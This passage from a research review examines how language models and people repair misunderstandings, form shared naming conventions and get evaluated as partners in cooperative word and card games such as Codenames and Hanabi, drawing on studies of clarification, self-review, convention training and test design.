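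Gevers and Daelemans also report that a model's success fell sharply as the number of guesses rose, with correlations of about −0.7, compared with −0.14 for people. In the static version, much of the models' correlation is built into the design, because only a model that succeeded could stop before using all ten guesses.

As with the replayed Decrypto games, the clue giver was responding to somebody else's mistakes. For example, a hint about height might help someone who answered "Louvre Pyramid" to the Eiffel Tower clues, but it would give little help to a model that answered "Statue of Liberty" and might need a hint about Europe. The models were also mostly small or from before mid-2025, and the one reasoning model sometimes reached its 1,000-token limit before answering.

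### When partners can ask

Free conversation gives partners many more ways to recover. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) uses the standard terms from the study of conversation, in which a repair begins when someone signals a problem and ends when someone fixes it. Either partner can do either part. A guesser might ask "which red piece?" and the clue giver might answer "the one with three stripes". The repair succeeds only if the answer addresses the question and the guesser acts on the answer. Ideally, both partners also remember the answer so they don't have to repair the same thing again.

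Zeng and colleagues give examples of confirmation going wrong in the basket game, where GPT-5.2 played with people and with copies of itself. As the guesser, the AI routinely confirmed, whether or not there was any doubt. It often repeated the clue giver's whole description, while people typed "done" or "got it". In some sessions it ended every turn with a question. The prompt suggested confirming when necessary, which may have encouraged the habit, but the AI did not limit it to baskets that were easy to confuse. A partner who gets the same question about every basket can't tell which ones are causing trouble.

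Confirming did not guarantee a correct choice, either. In some games between two copies of the AI, the guesser asked a question, the clue giver seemed to clear up the problem, and the guesser still placed the wrong basket. Occasionally, the guesser placed the right basket after a description of a different one. To tell whether a repair has worked, a researcher therefore has to check what the guesser does next as well as what the partners say to each other.

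In one game with a human guesser, the AI had to describe one of two very similar baskets. The person pointed out that both fitted the description and asked for more detail. The AI said to choose the darker one with the narrower band, and the person got it right. In the next round, the person had to ask about the same band again, including whether it had a zigzag pattern, and again chose correctly. In the third round, the AI described a different basket, and the person placed it. In the fourth, it described a basket the person had already placed. The person replied "that was already placed", and the AI answered "Got it" and told them it was correct, acknowledging the correction without noticing its own mistake.

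Zeng and colleagues also report that some human guessers began by asking questions, then gave up when they seemed to realise that the AI was not a capable partner. The researchers have not yet analysed repair systematically, so these examples don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

### A benchmark for common ground

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured repair more systematically, using a puzzle based on earlier experiments with human pairs. The clue giver sees a pattern made of four pieces, and the guesser has to build it from a set of 24, many of which look alike. After a practice puzzle, each pair solved four more. The same four pieces appeared each time in a new pattern, so pairs could reuse names that had worked.

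Forty people played with GPT-4.1 (2025), half as the clue giver and half as the guesser. In half of the pairs, the clue giver could see the guesser's progress, in the form of a snapshot that arrived with each of the guesser's messages. The other pairs had to rely on text alone. Poelitz and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 label each message by what it did:

- Presentation introduces a piece, for example "place the red piece at the top".
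- Clarification asks which piece the partner means.
- Repair tries to correct a misunderstanding, whether or not anyone asked.
- Acceptance shows that the partner is satisfied and ready to move on.

Pairs with a shared view completed more puzzles correctly than pairs without one, a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. But neither group improved significantly over the trials. In pairs with a shared view, human clue givers used fewer words as they went on, as people do with each other, but AI clue givers did not.

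In mixed pairs without a shared view, both the AI guessers and the human clue givers made significantly fewer clarifications and repairs than those with a shared view, even though they had more reason to ask questions. Most of their messages simply accepted what the other had said. In earlier experiments, by contrast, human pairs talked more to make up for what they couldn't see.

Poelitz and colleagues suggest that people stopped trying because the AI often did nothing useful with their questions. In one game without a shared view, the human guesser asked "is that right?" after placing a piece. The AI replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece instead of asking the person to describe what they had placed. In another game, with the AI as guesser, a person told it to rotate a piece 90 degrees. When the piece came up in the next puzzle, the AI again placed it without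 rotating it, and the person had to repeat the instruction.

A falling number of questions is hard to interpret. With a shared view, guessers asked for clarification less often over time, as expected of partners who are coming to understand each other. But the clue givers kept making repairs and the pairs did not solve more puzzles, so the guessers may have been relying on the clue givers to spot mistakes. Fewer questions are a good sign only if accuracy stays the same or improves.

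Some people avoided misunderstandings by adapting to the AI guesser. It mentioned the identification numbers that its software used for the pieces, and human clue givers began to use them too, with instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". The numbers removed any doubt about which piece they meant, but people had to remember them or ask the AI for a list.

The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and it included no new human pairs. People may also put less effort into repairing misunderstandings with a machine from the start. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie, in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding if they believed their partner was an AI.

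### Clarification in ordinary chats

Real conversations with chatbots show a similar imbalance. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with several OpenAI models. The models asked for clarification or cleared up a possible misunderstanding in 2 per cent of their turns, while users did so in 6 per cent of theirs. Users corrected a misunderstanding by the models in another 18 per cent of their turns. In nearly half of their turns, the models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for.

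A rate of 2 per cent is not necessarily too low. In other conversations, where a person played the assistant, the assistants also asked for clarification in only 2 per cent of turns, but their users had to make repairs in just 3 per cent. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the timing of an assistant's questions is what matters, and a count of them does not measure timing.

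Early failures also predicted later ones. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message dealt with a misunderstanding was 12 per cent at the start and 30 per cent if the user's previous message had dealt with one. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8 and 32 per cent. One failed repair may well lead to another, as in the basket game. But a vague request or a task that the model cannot do would also cause trouble several times in a row, so we can't tell from the logs whether the first failure caused the next.

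Shaikh and colleagues turned some of these requests into a benchmark called RIFTS, which tests whether a model asks a question when one is needed and otherwise just answers. Models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, responded appropriately 96 per cent of the time when no question was needed, but only about 2 per cent when one was.

The researchers also trained a small model to predict from a user's request whether trouble was likely. When it predicted trouble, they told Llama 3.1 8B to ask a question. This raised Llama's overall score to 54 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the best model without such help. Even a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B could evidently ask questions when told to, but it lacked a way to decide when. The test favours this method, though, because the researchers had used the same kind of predictor to select the requests.

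A model also has to respond sensibly when a user questions its answer. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested five models on more than 5,000 maths problems, about half of them unsolvable, and followed each answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?" On the solvable problems, GPT-4o kept 99 per cent of its correct answers but also more than 70 per cent of its wrong ones. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 corrected 62 to 70 per cent of its wrong answers, but kept only 57 to 69 per cent of its correct ones. A user therefore learns little from whether a model changes its answer, unless they know how that model tends to react. A guesser in a word game has more reason to change its answer when challenged than a model solving a maths problem, because the model can check the maths itself, while the clue giver may be the only one who knows which card is right.

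### Reviewing a clue before sending it

A clue giver can try to prevent a misunderstanding by checking a clue before the partner sees it. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* with a much smaller version of Codenames. Each board had six words, and the clue giver had to link three of them, the targets, with one clue. On one board, the targets were SINGER, TATTOO and LONG, and the words to avoid were WHITEBOARD, ROPE and SOLE. The guesser chose up to three words, gaining a point for each target and losing one for each mistake.

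After giving a clue, the model received it back with the full board and its own reasoning. It had to judge whether the clue fitted all three targets and whether it might lead the guesser to a wrong word, then keep the clue or replace it. The same model also played the guesser, but it did not review its guesses. Each model played 400 games.

| Clue giver | Average score without review | Average score with review | Clues changed |
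| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.89 | 2.07 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.20 | 1.29 | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 1.18 | 1.22 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 99% |

Review helped four of the five models, but only the two Gemini models improved by a statistically significant amount. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse, and Stav and colleagues point out that it replaced nearly every clue, including good ones. But Flash Lite replaced 85 per cent of its clues and still improved, so frequent changes were not always harmful. The review also gave each model a second chance to think about the board. Without a comparison in which the model thought for longer before its first clue, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the review itself.

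A review can catch mistakes that the clue giver has enough information to recognise. In van Schelven's games, for example, the clue giver overlooked FLUTE when giving the clue "music: 2". A review might also have caught many of the illegal clues that ended games in the *MINDGAMES* contest.

But nothing on the board shows whether the partner has different associations. In the earlier BANK example, a type A clue giver will prefer "river" to "loan" however often she checks, even though a type B guesser would probably pick BOAT. She reviews the clue using the same associations that produced it, so she learns nothing new about the guesser. Stav and colleagues could not have detected this problem, because the guesser was always a copy of the clue giver.

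The embedding players show that a thorough check can achieve little on its own. Kim and colleagues' rule already compares every clue with every card, so a second check with the same embedding would approve the same clue, even if the partner's embedding ranks the cards differently.

The clue giver might review the clue better by asking what else the word could mean to somebody. They could then think of boats and switch to "loan", which is safer with a stranger. To find out whether this particular guesser thinks of boats, they still need to see a guess or, if the rules allow it, ask a question.

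## Training models to form conventions

People who play several rounds together usually settle on short names, but language models seldom do so with a human partner. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, instructions made GPT-5 about as brief as a person, but human-AI pairs remained much less accurate than human pairs. Training experiments can reveal more about the cause because researchers change what a model learns from and see whether conventions appear.

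### Adapting to one partner during the game

Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, began with a small network that could write captions for photographs and pick which of four photographs best fitted a description. After every turn, they adjusted the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to fit what the current partner had just said. The network could therefore learn new associations, unlike the adaptive players in the Codenames simulations, which could only switch between fixed embeddings.

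For a description u of a picture o, each adjustment aimed to increase the following quantity (leaving out the weight on each part):

log P(u | o) + log P(o | u) − penalty

The first term makes the partner's wording more likely for that picture. The second makes the wording fit that picture better than the other three. The penalty grows if the network starts to describe unrelated photographs differently, which would mean it was forgetting ordinary English while learning one person's habits.

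In the main test, 57 people described four very similar photographs to the network, six times each. Its accuracy rose from 37 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected by chance, to 93 per cent. People shortened their messages as it improved, in one case from "there's a sign that says rain garage" to "rain garage". A copy of the network with its original weights stayed close to chance on the same messages, so the improvement did not come simply from people finding words that the network could already match to the photographs. Without the penalty, adapting to one set of photographs lowered accuracy on other people's descriptions of other photographs by 10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the full method.

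As the clue giver, the network played with another 53 people and learned only from correct guesses. After a success with "two men are sitting on a bench", it also learned that "two men" and "a bench" might work. Its messages became much shorter while accuracy stayed high. In simulations where it did not learn from these shorter phrases, its messages did not get shorter. Hawkins and colleagues also tried a simple penalty on length, but this cut off the ends of sentences and left messages of little use, such as "a couple" for "a couple of zebra standing next to trees".

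### Rewarding success and brevity

*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, by Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, moved the training to before the game. Their clue giver, based on the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, keeps the same weights during play and adapts by reading the record of earlier turns. The researchers produced the training data in four steps:

1. A clue-giver model and a guesser model play a repeated reference game with four pictures and 20 turns.
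2. On each turn, the clue giver writes four descriptions of the target, and the guesser responds to each one separately.
3. The program finds the shortest description that worked and marks it as better than every description that was longer or failed.
4. It picks one of the four descriptions at random, adds it and the guess to the record, and goes on to the next turn.

Suppose the target is a photograph of a dog on a sofa, and another photograph also shows a dog. The clue giver tries "a brown dog asleep on a striped sofa", "brown dog on a sofa", "dog on sofa" and "dog". Only "dog" fails, so the preferred description is "dog on sofa", the shortest that works. The program pairs it with each of the other three. Later in the game, "sofa" may be enough, because the guesser has seen what "dog on sofa" meant.

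Vaduguru and colleagues did not penalize the model for each word, because they would have had to search for the right balance between shorter descriptions and correct guesses. Instead, their method ranks successful descriptions above failed ones, and uses length only to rank the successful ones, shorter ones first. The ranking doesn't compare a description with earlier ones, so it doesn't directly reward the model for reusing words. The model can still learn to reuse them because familiar words help the guesser.

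The researchers simulated 500 games with photographs and 400 with abstract tangram figures, then trained the clue giver to prefer the better description in each pair. They say the method needs no additional human data. It needs no recordings of people playing repeated games, but the simulated guesser learned its task from human captions, and the researchers used people's descriptions of tangrams to prepare both models for those figures.

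A model trained only for success was more accurate with people than the model trained for both success and brevity, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7 per cent over the game. It had learned to repeat whole descriptions. A model trained only for brevity wrote short messages that a GPT-5-mini guesser could barely use, with accuracy on photographs close to chance.

### Tests with human guessers

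Sixty-five people played with photographs and 60 with tangrams. Each was meant to play one game with the fully trained model and one with a comparison model. The table shows how results changed during the games with the fully trained model.

| | Photographs | Tangrams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message length | 41% shorter | 29% shorter |
| Successful guesses | up 16% | up 27% |
| Response time by the fourth repetition | 52% faster | 35% faster |

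By the last repetition, people also responded significantly faster to this model than to either comparison model. Some of the time saved must have been reading time, so faster responses don't necessarily mean people found the descriptions clearer. In the photograph games, players rated all the models highly and had no clear favourite. In the tangram games, they preferred the trained model to the one it was built from.

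The size of the effect also depended on the starting model. When Vaduguru and colleagues trained another model, Pixtral, in the same way, its messages to a GPT-5-mini guesser shrank by only 13 per cent.

Some of the human clue givers did not form conventions. Nine of the 30 who described photographs and six of the 12 who described tangrams kept changing their wording. Guessers took longer to respond to these clue givers.

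### Learning from television scripts

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained models on human examples without rewarding successful communication. They ran a program over 2,000 television scripts to find phrases that referred to the same thing, and kept cases where a later mention was shorter than the first. In one scene from *Frasier*, for example, "the Seattle Christmas parade" becomes "the parade".

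Each example became a pair of almost identical lines. For a repeated mention, the better line used the short phrase and the worse one used the original long phrase. For a first mention, the line with the long phrase was better, because a model that learned only to be brief might say "the parade" to someone who had never heard of it. There were about 11,000 pairs for repeated mentions and 10,000 for first mentions.

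The researchers also put a special marker before each repeated mention, so the model could learn to recognise the repetition before choosing its words. They trained two small open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, in two stages. In the first, the models learned where to put the marker, while a penalty kept their other word choices close to those of the original models. In the second, training on the pairs made the better line in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

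The main test was a reference game with words in place of pictures. The clue giver had to describe one of four related items, such as a dustpan, a laundry basket, a broom and a bucket, without using any word on the cards. Each item came up six times, and GPT-4o mini was the guesser. Untrained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often wrote longer messages as the game went on and kept introducing new words. Between the first and last rounds, the trained Gemma's messages shrank by 26 per cent, from 42 characters to 31, and the trained Llama's by 14 per cent, from 48 to 42. People's messages ended at 17 characters, excluding the 35.5 per cent of participants who kept changing their wording, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions.

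In one game, the trained Gemma called the laundry basket "the big, open container with the handle", and the guesser chose the bucket. Gemma used the same words the next time, and the guesser chose correctly. By the fourth round, the description was "the container with the handle". This is a convention of a kind, but the guesser, rather than Gemma, corrected the misunderstanding. A person who had forgotten the first mistake might well have chosen the bucket again.

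The second test used 481 turns from recorded conversations in which an assistant answered questions from a document, on subjects such as social security. The models completed the assistant's reply, and GPT-4o judged which of two replies referred to an earlier topic more concisely. The trained Gemma won 121 comparisons with its original version and lost 45, while the trained Llama won 135 and lost 46. Most of the rest were ties. Training on television dialogue evidently affected how the models wrote in a very different setting, but GPT-4o judged only conciseness, so the test didn't measure whether a user would have understood the shorter phrase.

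### Why untrained models lack conventions

These experiments suggest that reusing words and shortening descriptions have different causes. Vaduguru and colleagues' success-only model repeated its descriptions without shortening them, as did a version of Hua and colleagues' models trained on only the good examples, without the worse alternatives. Copies of GPT-5 also reused long descriptions almost unchanged. A model with a record of the game seems to repeat descriptions fairly readily, but to shorten them only under some pressure against the longer version.

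A lack of such pressure is therefore a good explanation for the long messages. Vaduguru and colleagues also cite evidence that training on human ratings, a standard step in making chatbots, leads to longer responses. But Hua and colleagues produced shorter messages without an explicit penalty by training models to imitate people. They point out that these models learn what people's language looks like without considering effort or usefulness. Each study shows one way to produce convention-like behaviour, but neither can establish which missing factor matters most in an ordinary chatbot.

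Exposure to human conversation is evidently not enough, since the untrained models had presumably read many dialogues in which people shorten names. The paired examples may have worked because they isolated this difference from everything else that changes in a conversation.

### The price of shorter messages

Both methods made messages shorter without lowering accuracy over the course of a game, but the shorter messages worked somewhat less well than longer ones. People did better with Vaduguru and colleagues' success-only model than with the brief one. In the word game, Hua and colleagues' trained models began slightly less accurate than the originals but had nearly caught up by the last round.

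Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, found a similar trade-off with single descriptions. They trained a clue giver with a simulated guesser that predicts where a person would look after each word. One reward rule credits only the words up to the point where the predicted gaze reaches the target, plus the decision to stop. With human guessers, training on gaze cut descriptions from 15.4 words to as few as 4.0 and raised success from 75.2 per cent to as much as 80.0. Training on the final choice alone raised success to as much as 86 per cent but lengthened descriptions to as many as 24.4 words.

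This experiment had no repeated rounds, so the shorter descriptions did not come from a shared history. A drop in length after training is not, by itself, evidence of a convention. To show one, the model has to start with a fuller description and shorten it as its partner learns.

### What carries over from other games

*PLAYPEN* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) tested whether practice at some dialogue games improves a model's play at others. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on seven games, including Taboo, a reference game and versions of Wordle, and held back others, including Codenames. One version of the model learned to imitate successful games played by a range of models. Another used reinforcement learning, playing each game several times and learning from the scores.

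Imitation raised the overall score on new rounds of the training games from 19 to 40, but slightly lowered the score on the unseen games, from 25 to 23. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the training games only to 25, but raised the score on the unseen games to 34. The Codenames results, calculated from the reported changes, follow the same pattern.

| Training | Games completed without a rule violation | Score in completed games | Overall score |
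| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43% | 16% | 7% |
| Imitation | 25% | 21% | 5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 47% | 31% | 15% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 39% | 18% | 7% |

These percentages are consistent with only nine wins in 130 games before training and 19 after reinforcement learning. Imitation can also improve results on unseen games. It raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on these games from 47 to 54, although the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell from 60 to 26. Horst and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning on the larger model because of the expense.

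The trained models played Codenames with copies of themselves, so the gain does not show whether they would play better with unfamiliar partners. Part of the gain also came from following the rules more closely. After reinforcement learning, for example, the model named fewer targets that were not on the board.

### Speaking and listening

Vaduguru and colleagues trained and tested their model only as a clue giver. Its human partners couldn't introduce names of their own, so we don't know whether it would follow someone who started calling a figure "the batman". Hua and colleagues' reference game has the same limitation. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) notes that psychologists treat producing and understanding language as related but separate abilities, and that success at understanding does not guarantee success at producing. We have no reason to assume that success at producing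 guarantees success at understanding either.

Hawkins and colleagues' network used the same probabilities to write descriptions and to interpret them, so what it learned in one role was available in the other. But the researchers tested the two roles with different people and different sets of photographs, and nobody switched roles during a game.

The *PLAYPEN* results are weak evidence that practice in one role can carry over to another. During reinforcement learning, the model was always the guesser in Taboo and the instruction follower in the reference game, with GPT-4o mini in the other role. In Codenames, it had to give clues as well, and its overall score still doubled. But better guessing and fewer broken rules could explain this even if its clues did not improve. A clearer test would pair the model with the same outside partner in each role, before and after training.

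### Training with one partner and playing with another

Vaduguru and colleagues' clue giver learned from a simulated guesser and then did well with people, which is the best evidence here that such training also works with a different kind of partner. Hua and colleagues did not test their trained models with people. In a pilot of 49 games, human clue givers got similar results with human and GPT guessers, but people might find a trained model's description, such as "the round thing", harder to follow than another person's.

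Doing well with people in general is also different from adapting to a particular person. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) objects that Hua and colleagues' models acquired their behaviour through optimisation rather than through interaction with a partner. This is partly right, because training supplied the general habit of shortening descriptions, although the names themselves still formed during a game. A model could apply that habit in much the same way with everyone. Neither study replaced the guesser halfway through to see whether the model would return to fuller descriptions.

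Training gave the clue giver little incentive to distinguish between partners, because the simulated guesser was always the same model. In the BANK example, a clue giver trained only with type A guessers would learn to say "river" without learning that some guessers think of boats.

Training directly on Codenames can have the same problem. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, a fixed copy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash guesses from each clue. The clue giver's reward is the share of targets found minus the share of wrong words chosen, with a further deduction for guesses not on the board. If Gemini finds three of four targets and picks one of four wrong words, the reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A clue that most people would understand gets no extra reward if Gemini misses it. The researchers were interested in creativity, so they tested the trained models on creativity and reasoning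 tasks and did not measure how well the clues worked with other guessers.

Training with several partners does not necessarily solve this. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) describes a population of ten agents that learn from reference games with one another. Such a population can develop community conventions, but these help a newcomer only if they already share them. To adapt to a stranger, a clue giver needs practice with guessers who differ, and a way to tell them apart. Vaduguru and colleagues mention a 2021 method by Hao Zhu, Graham Neubig and Yonatan Bisk that comes closer to providing both. It trains a separate model to predict a guesser's next response from the earlier turns, and the clue giver uses those predictions to choose what to say. The clue giver's descriptions became more successful as the game went on, although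 the method did not aim to shorten them.

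## Designing a cooperative AI test from a word game

A win rate does not show why a pair won. The partners may have had similar associations from the start, the AI may have learned how its partner reads clues, or it may have given clues so cautious that almost anyone would have understood them. The choice of partners, measures and controls determines whether a test can distinguish these explanations. The test also needs enough games to detect differences between models.

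### Choosing the partners

| Partner | What good results support | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of the model | It follows the rules and its clues fit its own associations | Whether anyone else would understand it |
| Other models | Its play doesn't depend on one model's habits | Whether people would understand it |
| Scripted partners | It can recognise a type of partner that the tester defined | Whether real people fall into such types |
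| Recorded people | It can follow clues meant for somebody else | What happens when the person can respond |
| Models that imitate people | It copes with the habits found in the recordings | Whether the imitation reacts as a person would |
| Live people | It can communicate with strangers like those in the study | How it would do with people from other backgrounds |

AI partners are most useful for ruling models out, since a model that fails with copies of itself isn't ready for people. Recordings of people, as in the Decrypto replay, are better evidence of how a model communicates with them.

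With scripted partners, unlike human ones, the tester knows the right answer. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) paired people and AI players with artificial partners that followed different strategies in The Mind, a game in which players put down numbered cards in ascending order without communicating. A Codenames tester could script a guesser who always takes "river" to mean riverbanks, and count how many turns the model takes to start relying on that interpretation.

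### Models that imitate people

A human proxy is a program trained to play as people do, so that researchers can run thousands of games without recruiting anyone. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built proxies for Hanabi, a card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint from a limited supply. Each hint points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number.

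The researchers started with 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live and trained a network to predict each player's next move from the game so far. This clone played badly in situations that the recordings did not cover. The two versions they trained scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of games with their own copies. The researchers therefore continued the training through self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from the clone:

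loss = (1 − λ) · self-play loss + λ · D(clone, proxy)

D measures how much the two programs' probabilities for the next move differ. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary self-play, which would produce private habits, while setting it to 1 makes the proxy only copy the clone. Proxies trained with a value in between averaged about 23 points and scored zero in at most 0.1 per cent of games.

In two-player games, the proxies' first choice matched the human move 63 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the clones' did. An exact match is a strict test because a position often allows several sensible moves, and the human move was among the proxy's top four 95 per cent of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did.

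Anyone who wants to test an agent registers the experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. The proxies stay on the researchers' server, so nobody can train against them.

The main limitation is that the proxies imitate players who have all studied the same conventions. The recorded players used the H-group conventions, a set of strategies written down by the hanab.live community, although Dizdarević and colleagues point out that players mix these strategies in different ways. The two proxies for each version of the game also learned from the same recordings, so they are not two independent strangers. The researchers had not yet tested the proxies in live play with people.

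*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) shows that test results can depend heavily on the choice of human-like partner. One established Hanabi program averaged 19.7 points with the proxies but only 5.2 with the Will-Hanabi bot, a hand-written program that also follows H-group conventions.

Proxies for a word game would be harder to build. Cultural Codes, the Codenames Duet dataset, covers only 153 people and is far smaller than the Hanabi data. A network trained on all of them would also learn a blend of their associations. It might treat "bow" as part of a ship on one board and "deck" as a pack of cards on the next, which a sailor probably wouldn't. A better proxy would imitate one person, and could be tested by checking whether it predicts that person's later guesses better than it predicts other people's.

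### Scores and partner ratings

Each of the usual measures can mislead if reported alone:

- Win rate is easy to understand, but it treats a narrow escape and an easy win alike.
- Turns to win usually leaves out lost games, so a reckless clue giver who wins rarely but quickly looks good. A combined rating such as CoLT avoids this, if the tester accepts its weights.
- Accuracy by round shows whether a pair improves, which an average over the whole session hides.
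- Words used is informative in picture games but not in Codenames. It needs accuracy beside it, because a model can be brief and incomprehensible.
- Partner ratings show whether people would want to play with the AI again, which none of the other measures does.

Players' ratings of an AI partner can differ from what the game scores suggest. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, a 2021 MIT Lincoln Laboratory study by Siu, Peña and colleagues, had 29 people play three games with each of two programs. One, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules. The other learned through Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues designed for play with strangers. Participants did not know which program they were playing with, and the order varied.

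The scores did not differ significantly between the programs, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Three people reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play program, and all three gave SmartBot the highest preference rating. One of them had totalled 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. Experienced players were especially critical of Other-Play. One participant said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is," after giving it several hints and watching it throw the cards away.

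With 29 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference in score, so it doesn't show that the programs played equally well. The people whose two totals differed most had mostly scored higher with Other-Play, the program that people disliked. Scores also rose in the second set of games, whichever program came second. If everyone had played with the programs in the same order, this practice effect would have looked like a difference between the programs.

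In a larger study from the same laboratory, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played with two of eight Hanabi programs. The correlation between a pair's score and the person's rating of their teamwork was 0.35. It fell to 0.20 when the researchers excluded a program that moved at random, which everyone disliked, so scores then accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Among the remaining seven programs, a program's average score with other kinds of program did not significantly predict its ratings, although seven is a small sample.

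Some learned programs now had among the highest ratings, so people had not simply objected to machine learning. Obvious blunders seem to have been part of the problem. Participants could press a button when a partner's move looked questionable. When they pressed it after the program played a card, 43 per cent of the presses followed a card that the program had enough information to identify as unplayable. In Codenames, a clue like "music: 2" with FLUTE still on the board might damage trust similarly, even if the pair wins.

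Scores and ratings can also agree. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested an adaptive program with 119 people in a version of Overcooked, a game about running a kitchen together. It outscored both comparison programs, and people rated it as more fluent and trustworthy than one of them. Because scores and ratings agree in some cases but not others, a tester can't assume that one can replace the other.

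*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) offers two ready-made questionnaires, one on how cooperative the partner was and one on whether the two players felt like a team. Both have versions for human partners, so a tester can compare an AI with a person. In the researchers' Hanabi study, 94 students played without knowing whether their partner was human, but found out just before they filled in the questionnaires. Their answers may therefore partly reflect what they think of AI in general. A blind test should collect the ratings before players learn who their partner was, using neutral wording such as "my partner".

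### A random chooser and other controls

The simplest control is a guesser who ignores the clues and picks cards at random. In one-team Codenames, this guesser finds a team card on the first pick 36 per cent of the time (9 cards in 25) and wins about 7 per cent of games by uncovering all nine team cards before the assassin or the last of the opponent's eight. A model has to beat these rates before its results can count as evidence that it understands clues.

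*Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) shows why it is not enough for a model to respond differently to different boards. The task comes from the board game Deception: Murder in Hong Kong. A clue giver sees two lists of ten objects and knows the target pair, one object from each list. They can send only one description from a fixed menu, and their partner must work out which of the 100 possible pairs they mean.

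On one item, the pair is a grapefruit and a faucet, and the menu has six sizes. "About the size of a football" describes the pair best, but it also describes many other objects. "About the size of a chicken egg" describes the pair less well and still gives the partner more help, because it fits fewer of the alternatives. If f(o, h) is how well description o fits pair h, the probability that the partner should give to the target h* is

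P(h* | o) = f(o, h*) / Σ f(o, h), where the sum runs over all 100 pairs.

The football description has a fit of 1.00 and the egg description 0.58. Suppose the fits over all pairs add up to 40 for the football and 15 for the egg (these totals are invented). Dividing each fit by its total gives the target a probability of 2.5 per cent after the football description and 3.9 per cent after the egg description.

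Huynh rescaled these probabilities for each item so that the least helpful description scored 0 and the most helpful scored 1. On the 125 items in the main analysis, random choice averaged 0.459 and always sending the best-fitting description averaged 0.691. Huynh tested seven small open models, each with three methods of turning its word probabilities into a choice, for a total of 21 combinations.

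All 21 models responded to the item shown. When the menu was reordered, they repeated their choice more often than a general preference for certain descriptions would explain. But for 8 of the 21, the chosen descriptions could not be distinguished from random choices in how much they helped the partner. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.30), so a model could respond quite reliably to something about the objects that was of little use to the partner.

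A simple program that chose the description closest in meaning to the target pair scored 0.640, better than most of the models. Without this second control, a tester might have credited some models with reasoning about the partner even though they did worse than the program.

The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and six of the eight failures came from versions without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about current leading models. Only one of the four menus Huynh tried, the size menu, gave usable results, and there are no human scores yet. But the flaw in the reasoning would be the same for a stronger model. A Codenames player that always gives the same sensible-looking clue for the same board is consistent, but its partner may still miss the targets.

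Huynh used a fixed menu because the open choice of clues in Codenames makes exact calculations impossible. A tester can come closer to a fixed menu by limiting clue givers to a list of, say, 500 words and including one that picks from it at random. The guesser's options are already limited to the cards on the board. The model should answer with the word itself rather than a letter, because the models' choices carried no information about the objects when the menu options were lettered.

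Testing whether the model learns about its partner requires another control. The tangram study's pseudo-dyads, or artificial pairs, can be adapted to test accuracy. The tester gives the model the record of its games with this partner on some boards and the record of somebody else's games on others. If the model does equally well with both, it has learned about the game or about people in general, but not about this partner.

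### How many games are enough

In the live trial by Jaramillo and colleagues, the program that combined word2vec and GloVe won four of its ten games as clue giver. The Wilson interval gives a range of true win rates that fit such a result reasonably well. For a win rate p in n games, with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.4 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 17 to 69 per cent, so the program could be a poor partner or a fairly good one. GPT-2 won six of its ten games in the same role, which gives an interval of 31 to 83 per cent. The trial therefore provides almost no basis for ranking the two.

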